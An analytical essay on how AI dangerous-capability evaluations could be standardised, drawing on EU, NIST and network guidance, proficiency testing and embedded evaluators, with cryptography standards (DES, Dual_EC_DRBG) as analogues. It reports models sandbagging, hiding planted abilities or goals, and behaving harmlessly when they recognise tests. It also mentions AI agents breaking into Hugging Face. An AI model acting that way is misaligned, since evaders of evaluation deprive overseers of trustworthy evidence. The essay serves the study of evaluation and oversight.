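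The Code's drafters clearly knew that elicitation would often fall short, because they require companies to add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation when comparing a model with their risk limits. The Code lets each company choose the size of the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate". A committee could set a number without knowing how to elicit a model's capabilities, but it would need evidence of how large the shortfall usually is. Results such as UK AISI's gain from improving its scaffold provide some of that evidence.

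The reporting duties are the most demanding part of the chapter. A company must send the AI Office a report that describes how it elicited the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Only national security law justifies redactions, so the company can't leave out a scaffold to keep it from competitors, though the public gets at most a summary.

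It is harder to make random transcripts look better than they are than to do the same with a description. If a model refuses or gives up in 30% of its runs, as one did in UK AISI's transcript study, five random transcripts will include at least one such run about 83% of the time. If the problem affects only 5% of runs, the chance drops to about 23%. A harness that discards the model's reasoning would affect all five transcripts, but the reader would have to notice that something was missing. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs worried that the AI Office might not have enough readers who could do this. In a statement published with the Code, they supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people and wrote that nobody there had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

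Reporting seems to have replaced measurable targets during the drafting of the EU code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, said not to expect any in the final version, and had sharper reporting commitments instead.

The same chapter gives detailed methods for protecting unreleased models. Companies should encrypt them with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a special chip, or achieve the same aim in another way. Encryption is an old field with settled, published practice that the drafters could copy. For elicitation, they gave examples introduced by "such as". Secrecy or a lack of settled methods could explain the difference, but the Code alone doesn't show which mattered more.

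### Guidance from organisations that run the tests

Guidance from people with access to the know-how helps us tell these explanations apart. If secrecy were the only obstacle, government institutes and developers should be able to write much more specific clauses than the Code's drafters did.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI opened for comment in January 2026. AI 800-2 draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with leading American organisations. NIST calls its contents "preliminary best practices" and says consistent practices in the field "are only beginning to emerge". It asked commenters which practices in the draft were established and which were still emerging. The guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which are the easiest tests to standardise.

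The NIST draft's opening practices ask evaluators to define clear objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them, according to Princeton University researchers' comments on the draft. These are process clauses, and an evaluator can satisfy the first by writing down an objective. A careless evaluator could choose one that an easy benchmark happens to meet. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because a model can be accurate on average and still behave inconsistently.

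The international network's guidance covers elicitation in more detail. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by institutes in nine countries and the EU, is for third-party evaluators, including new ones. It recommends that evaluators document every change to a prompt or setting, with its reason and effect, and record the settings they discarded. This process clause makes practical sense because a list of failed attempts shows a reviewer how hard the team tried.

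NAAIMES also has a method clause, which suggests using two to five of a test's items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the setup, and 20% to 30% for the final score, with no overlap. A suite of 70 tasks would leave about 18 for the final score. If a model passed half of them, the usual margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way, which is too wide for many safety decisions. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more, so even this simple clause needs someone who knows when to depart from it.

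Another recommendation resembles a performance clause. Evaluators should check that their first results are broadly consistent with the developer's reported scores and investigate any large discrepancy, because the company hosting the model may be running a degraded version. This check takes little effort and would catch many faulty setups. However, it depends on the developer's own scores, which may not exist when an unreleased model is tested privately.

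NAAIMES gives no rule for deciding when elicitation is adequate. It asks for elicitation to a level relevant to the purpose of the evaluation, and relies on good records so that others can judge whether the test was "fair". It also acknowledges that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, and recommends studying the logs. Its scope excludes tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results, although dangerous-capability evaluation depends heavily on them.

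So organisations with far better access than an ordinary standards committee wrote mostly process clauses and a few general method clauses. This supports the view that unsettled methods are an obstacle in their own right. It isn't conclusive, because the network was writing for newcomers and had reasons to leave out sensitive techniques. But in a February 2026 post on the network's discussions in San Diego, UK AISI reported that the science had "yet to settle on best practice" for evaluating whole AI systems, which points to a gap in knowledge rather than to secrecy. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will next work on guidance that focuses particularly on agents. If that guidance contains specific, testable rules on scaffolds, the case that unsettled methods are an obstacle will look weaker.

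The developers' own association has been just as cautious. The report on capability assessments from the Frontier Model Forum describes three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the developer infers that it is safe too.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts think attackers lack. For a biological weapon this might be laboratory skill, so the testers find out whether the model can guide a beginner through laboratory procedures.
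- A threat simulation has people carry out a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and measures how much the model improves their success.

The relative assessment would make an attractive performance clause in a standard, because the committee could state it in one line and anyone could compare two scores. But it would also reward poor elicitation. A developer that reused last year's scaffold on a new model would treat both models consistently, but scaffolds transfer poorly, so the new model might score below its real ability and look safe. The Forum recommends checking for refusals and deliberate underperformance, which would catch some of these cases. The Code has a similar weakness. A company needn't bring in external evaluators for a model it considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the test for this includes having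 benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's. The Code does also require state-of-the-art benchmarks, a safety margin and no other known reason for concern.

The Forum makes none of these approaches compulsory. It calls its report a snapshot and says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". As a requirement, that would be a performance clause, with "rigorously" serving the same function as "adequately" in the committee's original duty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* explained why more frankly, noting that researchers had little scientific consensus to draw on.

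### Paperwork and the state of the art

Supporters of process standards can argue that waiting for settled methods would leave companies with no duties in the meantime. Barrett, Newman and colleagues take roughly this approach in their voluntary guidance for developers, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). They recommend that companies document the options they considered for reducing risk and the reasons for their choices. They also ask companies to track important risks that nobody can yet measure, which only a process clause could cover.

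Records also become more useful as methods improve. Full logs let UK AISI's researchers discover that a model had typed its refusals into the answer tool. Under the Code, companies keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. If a better scaffold reveals in 2028 that a model released in 2026 had a dangerous ability, investigators could use those records to check whether the original team had looked for it. A company that claims to have read transcripts when it hasn't is making a false statement, which is riskier for the company than making a poor judgement.

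However, a process standard certifies that a company has paperwork, and much of that paperwork is easy to get. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain template for the kind of document the Code requires, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. It helps an honest company that doesn't know where to start, but a careless company could also adapt it in an afternoon. METR warns that it may not fully meet the Code.

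How much harm this does depends on the legal effect of compliance. A company with excellent records and poor elicitation gains some undeserved trust by following a voluntary guideline, and would also gain the presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard. The Joint Research Centre's advice that harmonised standards should be precise enough to verify wouldn't prevent this, since process clauses are the easiest to verify. Process clauses therefore suit the Code or voluntary guidance now, but they are a poor basis for presuming that a company has met Article 55's duty to evaluate models, at least until somebody also checks the results.

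Drafters often use the phrase "state of the art" to avoid this problem. The phrase lets a clause keep up with the field without a new vote and stops a company from relying on a method everyone else has abandoned. But somebody has to decide what the state of the art is. In the Code's glossary, best practice means what is "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models, and the state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. Those companies therefore decide what counts as best practice, and the institutes and independent evaluators who study elicitation have no formal part in that decision.

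The forefront of research is a wider category, and outsiders can raise the standard here. UK AISI's published finding that a familiar token cap hides much of what newer models can do made it harder for any company to call that cap state of the art. Techniques that a developer keeps to itself don't raise the standard in this way, because a regulator can't hold one company to another's private scaffold, and the first company may not even know that it has fallen behind.

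Outsiders run into this problem when they try to check compliance with the duty. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, compares the public reports of eight developers with the Code's elicitation requirement. The evidence includes flexible token limits in cyber tests and repeated attempts at questions. Those details show that a company used a recognised technique, but not how close it came to the best possible result. For anyone without access to the model, a requirement about performance therefore becomes a requirement about reporting.

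The phrase would pose another difficulty for a European committee. The Commission's request for high-risk standards uses it to mean accepted good practice, whereas the Code uses it to mean the forefront beyond that. If the Commission also used the request's definition for general-purpose models, a company could gain a presumption of conformity for elicitation that falls short of what signatories of the Code have already promised.

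## Checking competence without seeing the method

The argument's third premise is that a committee can codify only what its members can see or check. An outsider may be able to check whether a method works even when evaluators keep it private.

A successful attack is easy to check. If a model finds the hidden string in a simulated network, the transcript shows that it can, whoever wrote the scaffold. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that it can't, yet safety decisions often rely on failed attacks, because developers release models partly on the grounds that testers couldn't get them to do something dangerous.

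### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, found this difficulty in another part of physics. His book *Changing Order* (1985) covers the dispute over Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with heavy aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either no detectable waves were reaching the Earth, or the other groups had built bad detectors. Physicists could not judge the detectors by whether they got the right answer, because they disagreed about what the right answer was. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. The laser builders had escaped it because anyone could see whether a laser burned its target.

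An evaluator who reports a low score is in the same position as Weber's critics, because either the model or the evaluator may be weak. To find out which, we need a trusted test of evaluators, and that test requires a model whose abilities somebody already knows.

The model may also have recognised the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive and can tell when it is being tested may behave harmlessly during the test and differently after release. Evaluators can sometimes notice this by reading the model's private reasoning, if the developer gives them access, but Apollo expects more capable models to hide it better.

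Biologists address a version of the regress with positive controls. Someone looking for a protein in treated cells also tests a sample known to contain it. If the method misses the protein there, failing to find it in the cells is not evidence that it is absent. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that AI safety evaluations are experiments too, and that readers should ask what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports. An older model with a well-documented ability could serve as a positive control, much like the reference model in METR's guidelines. This control is imperfect because a team that gets the expected score from last year's model may still have the wrong scaffold for this year's.

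### Two teams on one model

A regulator could also give the same model to two teams and compare their scores, which is most useful when the scores differ. If one team reports 20% and another reports 60% without any cheating by the model, the model can do at least what the second team saw, and the first team missed some of the model's ability. The regulator can conclude this without reading either scaffold.

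Agreement between the teams is harder to interpret. Suppose each team misses a certain kind of ability 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If they have the same blind spot, both will miss it 30% of the time, and the second team adds nothing. Frontier evaluators could easily share blind spots, since many use Inspect software, read the same published guidance and hire from the same laboratories.

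Government institutes have tried joint testing since 2024. In November of that year, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, testing its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. They reported that minor differences in method, and techniques for making a model cheaper to run, could change the results. The teams were cooperating and used ordinary benchmarks, which are much easier to repeat than a long cyberattack by an AI agent. Later exercises included more countries and tested agents. The exercises aimed to improve shared methods and haven't produced a general figure for how closely competent teams should agree.

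The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. For cyber abilities they largely used different tasks, so a reader can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the teams or the tasks. The Frontier Model Forum similarly complains that third-party assessors design and analyse their tests in different ways because no technical standard exists. A committee could fix part of this without any private knowledge by listing what two teams must keep the same before anyone compares their scores, such as the exact model version, the tasks, the scoring rule, the budget and the number of days.

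Evaluators often get too few days. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release and that it got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that time. AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. If a team with four days gets no better results than a developer that has had months, that is very weak evidence of the developer's skill.

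Reviewing the developer's test design takes less time than repeating the test. The Forum recommends this review as a separate kind of check but acknowledges that it can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. A reviewer of AISI's cyber tasks could have approved the design without learning that one model was typing its refusals into the answer tool.

### Models with a planted ability

A proficiency test avoids the circularity because the organiser knows the answer in advance. For AI evaluators, the organiser could train a model in some harmless skill, such as solving puzzles in an invented notation, and then train it not to show the skill under ordinary prompting. Teams would receive the model without being told any of this and report what it could do. The organiser would mark the reports without needing to know how the teams had worked.

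In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and gave it to four teams that didn't know the aim. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which couldn't see the model's weights or training data, did not. The experiment therefore tested access as well as skill, and an organiser who wants to compare skill has to give every team the same access.

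UK AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) was closer to dangerous-capability testing. One group prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second group tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Further training restored the underperforming models to full performance, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability.

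Five models are too few to certify a team, because even a perfect score on ten doesn't establish a high detection rate. A team that detects only 80% of planted abilities would find all ten about once in nine attempts. Statisticians usually set the lower limit at the detection rate that would produce a perfect score 5% of the time. For ten models, that rate is the tenth root of 0.05, or about 74%. A perfect score on ten models therefore supports only the claim that the team detects more than about 74% of planted abilities, at 95% confidence.

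To support a claim of 95%, the team needs a perfect record on 59 models, since 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. A perfect record is a harsh pass mark, though. A team that really does detect 99% of planted abilities would slip at least once in 59 models nearly half the time. The organiser can allow a miss or two by using more models:

| Misses allowed | Models needed to show a detection rate above 95% | Chance that a team with a true rate of 99% passes |
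|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The 59 models have to be separate, each with its own planted ability, because 59 runs on one model would show only that the team can repeatedly find that one ability. UK AISI's lightest testing takes one to two weeks per model, so 59 models would take a team more than a year. An organiser could spread the work over several rounds, perhaps 12 models every six months, but the team would then need two and a half years to finish, and its early results would be weak evidence of its skill with current models.

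The test also needs clean models, with nothing planted in them, because a team that declared every model dangerous would have a perfect detection rate. False alarms matter more when real cases are rare. If 5 models in 100 hide a dangerous ability, and a team catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 95, it will raise about five correct alarms and about five false ones, so half its warnings will be wrong. Showing that a team's false-alarm rate is below 5% takes another 59 clean models without a mistake, which doubles the work.

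According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a July 2025 UK AISI report found that many tests of whether models scheme against their developers relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that extreme examples help identify real dangers. That is a fair reason to look for bad behaviour, but extreme examples don't help estimate how often a team would report such behaviour in a harmless model.

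The most serious objection is that a planted ability may not resemble a real one. Weber made the same objection when physicists compared detectors by feeding them electrical pulses that imitated gravitational waves. His method of analysis did worse than his critics', and he argued that real waves might have a different form. Collins thought that accepting the test meant accepting that the imitation was close enough, which the test itself couldn't show.

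Organisers plant an ability in an AI model by training the model to hide it, so the test rewards teams that are good at unlocking hidden abilities. When teams miss a natural ability, it is probably mostly because the harness is faulty or the budget too small. An organiser could instead give teams a capable model in a harness that silently discards its reasoning, and see who notices. The organiser would know from its own runs how well the model does in a good harness. This would test the skill that OpenAI's researchers used on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, but only on the kinds of fault the organiser had thought of.

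Teams may also try harder when they know they are being tested, so some forensic laboratories slip prepared samples into ordinary casework. A developer could similarly send an evaluator a planted model as though it were a normal pre-release version, although the evaluator would have to agree in advance to occasional deception of this kind.

### Accrediting the laboratory

In other industries, accreditation bodies usually judge laboratories, rather than standards committees. They use ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, which covers staff skills, impartiality, records and the uncertainty of results. A laboratory may use a method it invented if it has validated it. The accreditation body sends assessors who know that type of testing to watch the staff work and read the procedures in confidence. The public sees a certificate and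 a list of the tests it covers.

Under accreditation, assessors see a laboratory's method, but the standards committee and the laboratory's competitors don't have to. An EU standard could therefore require evaluation by an accredited laboratory without specifying scaffolds. The assessors would need enough elicitation skill to tell good work from bad, so they would probably come from the same small group of organisations as the evaluators.

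ISO/IEC 17025 also expects laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons are available, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for organisations that run proficiency tests. No proficiency testing scheme appears to exist for eliciting dangerous capabilities. Without one, accreditation would have much the same weakness as a process clause. It would confirm that an evaluator keeps good records and calculates its uncertainty properly, but not that it is good at elicitation.

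The usual way of scoring proficiency tests could also go wrong for AI evaluators. When nobody knows the true answer, organisers often use the consensus of expert laboratories as the reference and fail any laboratory whose result is too far from it. This makes sense in chemistry, where an outlier has usually made a mistake, but in elicitation the outlier may be the only team that got it right. Such a scheme would have failed the OpenAI researchers who nearly tripled their model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, if the other participants had all used the official harness. A scheme for AI evaluators would have to reward the highest score that holds up when someone reads the transcripts.

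Accreditation also moves slowly. Assessors may leave up to two years between visits, while the cyber range that AISI expected to use for months lasted one generation of models. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. It could update its requirements faster than an international committee, but it would still need a way to identify good auditors.

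### Test questions that companies haven't seen

Hidden questions guard against contamination and tuning to a known test, so a good score on them is stronger evidence of real ability. According to ExecutiveGov, an American trade publication, NIST launched a testbed in July 2026 that measures models on sequestered data, which is test material the organiser keeps to itself.

A bad score is still ambiguous, because the organiser might have chosen a poor harness or budget when it ran the questions. Hidden tasks would be more useful for comparing evaluators. An organiser could give every team the same model and some practice tasks, collect the finished scaffolds, and run them all on tasks that no team had seen. It could then rank the teams by score without understanding why the best scaffold worked. However, the organiser would hold a copy of each scaffold, and a company might not hand over one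 that it also uses in its products. The ranking also wouldn't show how close the winner came to the best performance the model is capable of.

Keeping questions hidden is difficult when the model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. In general, such environments let a program run on a machine whose owner can't read what it is processing. If this works at scale, a tester could keep its questions secret from the developer without the developer having to reveal its model.

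In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up the American centre now called CAISI and runs an AI company, argues for more openness. He wants public, interpretable benchmarks and standardised testing tools that include formal reasoning checks. He cites mathematical results from an OpenAI system that came with proofs others could check independently. Proofs are an unusually good case because people can verify them without knowing how the system found them. Nobody can yet write a comparable proof that a model is unable to do something.

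### Reviewers inside the company

An outside auditor working inside the developer can examine the method directly and report a verdict to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's own statements and a view of the whole company. AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, but neither it nor AAL-3 is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

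In September 2026 two developers seemed to promise more than AAL-1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies had begun by late November, but on very different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives Anthropic's terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the four organisations working with OpenAI and what each will study.

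| Outside team | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Four months, with a list of approved staff to interview |
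| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

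METR has six people at Anthropic. The company can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. As described, this arrangement seems close to AAL-2.

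OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six and emphasizes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the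 relationships.

Most of this work concerns how models behave and how well companies monitor them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest thing to a check on evaluation skill, since Transluce staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests. But those tests cover conduct such as deception, not dangerous abilities. SecureBio's review at Anthropic covers dangerous abilities, but it is in the tier with the least access, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

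Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the general objection in its title, since a reviewer may see everything and still draw the wrong conclusion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) gives an example from the investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised the same worry about METR's team in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared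 its evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that banks get far larger teams and have decades of examined practice.

A committee that relied on an embedded reviewer would also have to take some of the evidence on trust. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research. The report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* marks where non-public evidence affected its conclusions, but METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Readers learn what a competent team concluded but can't repeat its reasoning.

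### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, and independence from the company they assess. Anthropic itself decided who met these criteria, and OpenAI likewise chose its own four assessors. Even a sincere developer may prefer a team whose methods resemble its own, which makes a shared blind spot more likely.

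More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on independence, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says that embedded evaluators should not belong to a frontier company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also recommends that companies bring in several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make shared blind spots a little easier to find. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its first embedded partner, the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps Anthropic sell its products to businesses. NPR noted that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest.

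According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but thinks pooled or government money should fund evaluators in the long term. METR takes no money from AI companies and covers its own costs at Anthropic, but it still depends on the companies in other ways. NPR reports METR's own disclosures that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. METR has disclosed more than most evaluators, so others may have similar ties that nobody has reported. METR also said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

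Complete separation between evaluators and developers may not be possible. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need real expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Independent funding and a cooling-off period between jobs would help, but neither would make an inexperienced team competent. A blind proficiency test would be useful because friends at a developer can't help a team find an ability that only the test's organiser knows about. The test would work only if the organiser was also independent of the developers.

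## Earlier standards built on knowledge the committee could not inspect

Committees in other fields have faced this problem for half a century, so their history is a test of the premise that committees can codify only what they can see or check. Cryptography standards bodies had to decide three times whether to accept a design that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied or advised on. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Bank supervisors and smart-card certifiers instead wrote standards that leave the private knowledge with the people who hold it.

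### DES and its unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's answer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted in 1977. The bureau published the whole algorithm, so anyone could run it and try to break it, but IBM didn't publish the reasons for the design.

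Most of the suspicion fell on the S-boxes, eight lookup tables that each take in six bits and give back four. DES mixes part of the secret key with half of the message, passes the result through the tables, and repeats this sixteen times. The tables are the only part of the cipher that isn't linear, so an attacker could easily break a version with badly chosen tables. The NSA had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the tables hid a weakness. In a paper revised in February 1990, Adams and Tavares still noted that some of the criteria for the tables had never been published.

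Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the IBM team knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, which the open literature didn't describe until around 1990. The team had built DES to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

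An attacker using differential cryptanalysis encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the difference between the two inputs to a table doesn't depend on the key. If a table often turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the cipher. When a pair comes out with the predicted difference, the attacker can work out part of the key.

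IBM's designers therefore required that, for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. They also connected the tables so that differences would spread. Coppersmith calculated that the attacker's best pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The attack works only if the pattern survives six times in a row, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10^14 tries. Biham and Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who had made the technique public, estimated that they would need about that many chosen messages. They wrote in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that DES had withstood all the attacks published until then.

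Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders could check much of his account by comparing the published tables with his criteria. Researchers had already inferred several of the criteria from the tables. IBM's private knowledge also had limits. A later attack, linear cryptanalysis, needed less data, and Coppersmith named a stricter rule that would have made DES more resistant to it but that, as far as he remembered, the team hadn't used.

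DES is therefore a counterexample to the third premise as stated. It resisted an attack that outsiders had never heard of because its designers had knowledge that outsiders couldn't inspect. But outsiders had no good way to know this in 1977 and had to trust IBM and the NSA. The weakness that eventually made DES insecure was public. Critics had said from the start that its 56-bit key was too short, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days by trying one after another.

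### Dual_EC_DRBG and two unexplained points

Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody can guess, and usually gets them from an algorithm that stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence. NIST included one such algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, in a June 2006 standard. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) reconstructed its history from drafts and emails, many of which NIST had released after freedom-of-information requests. They are critics of the algorithm, but the documents they quote are damaging even without their commentary.

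The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number s and computes its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. An observer can't recover s from the output.

Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can work out the generator's next secret number from its output. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities to reconstruct the point sQ. Multiplying that point by d gives the next secret number, since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, and all later output is then predictable. Whoever chose the points could easily have made sure of knowing d, and nobody can tell from the standard alone whether anyone does.

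The drafters could see the whole algorithm, but not where the points came from. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer working on the text, wrote in an internal draft that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help, including from the NSA's mathematicians. In October 2004 he asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. That private key would be the secret number an attacker needs. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected another way to generate Q, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood why this mattered.

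Two other participants, cryptographers from the company Certicom, had found the attack by January 2005 but apparently didn't report it. According to Kelsey, Microsoft's Niels Ferguson reported it to the American committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way". NIST then added an appendix explaining how users could generate their own points, but advised against doing so and allowed federal certification only for products that used the NSA's points.

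ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, had been working on its own draft without the generator, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted in 2003 approved that draft. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement, which included the generator and the same points. The committee dropped its draft in favour of the text from the member that seemed to know more, and ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005.

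In August 2007 Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow told a cryptography conference about the possible back door. They needed only the published algorithm to find it, but they couldn't show that anyone knew the secret value d. NIST kept the generator in its standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone did. In September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked NSA memos that appeared to confirm the back door, and NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm. NIST removed it from the draft guidance (NIST, 2014) and issued the final revision without it (NIST, 2015).

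Nobody has published the secret number, so the proof is still incomplete. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, and he challenged critics to recover real data with parameters of their own. Bernstein and other researchers had already come close to doing this. They replaced the points in several commercial products with points whose secret number they knew, then broke encrypted connections. For one product, the attack took a small computing cluster only a few seconds.

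DES and Dual_EC_DRBG would have looked much alike to a committee at the time. Each came with NSA advice, a published algorithm, and constants left unexplained on national-security grounds. Withholding the explanation protected users of DES but apparently left users of Dual_EC_DRBG exposed.

Without learning any secrets, the committee could have asked NIST to generate Q itself by a public procedure, which would have made it very hard for anyone to know d. The same requirement would have weakened DES, because randomly generated S-boxes are much weaker against differential cryptanalysis than the ones IBM carefully chose. Requiring a public procedure therefore works well when any ordinary value will do, but badly when quality depends on an expert's choice. Elicitation usually depends on such choices. A regulator can pick transcripts at random to stop a developer from choosing flattering ones,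 but it can't pick a scaffold at random and expect a good result.

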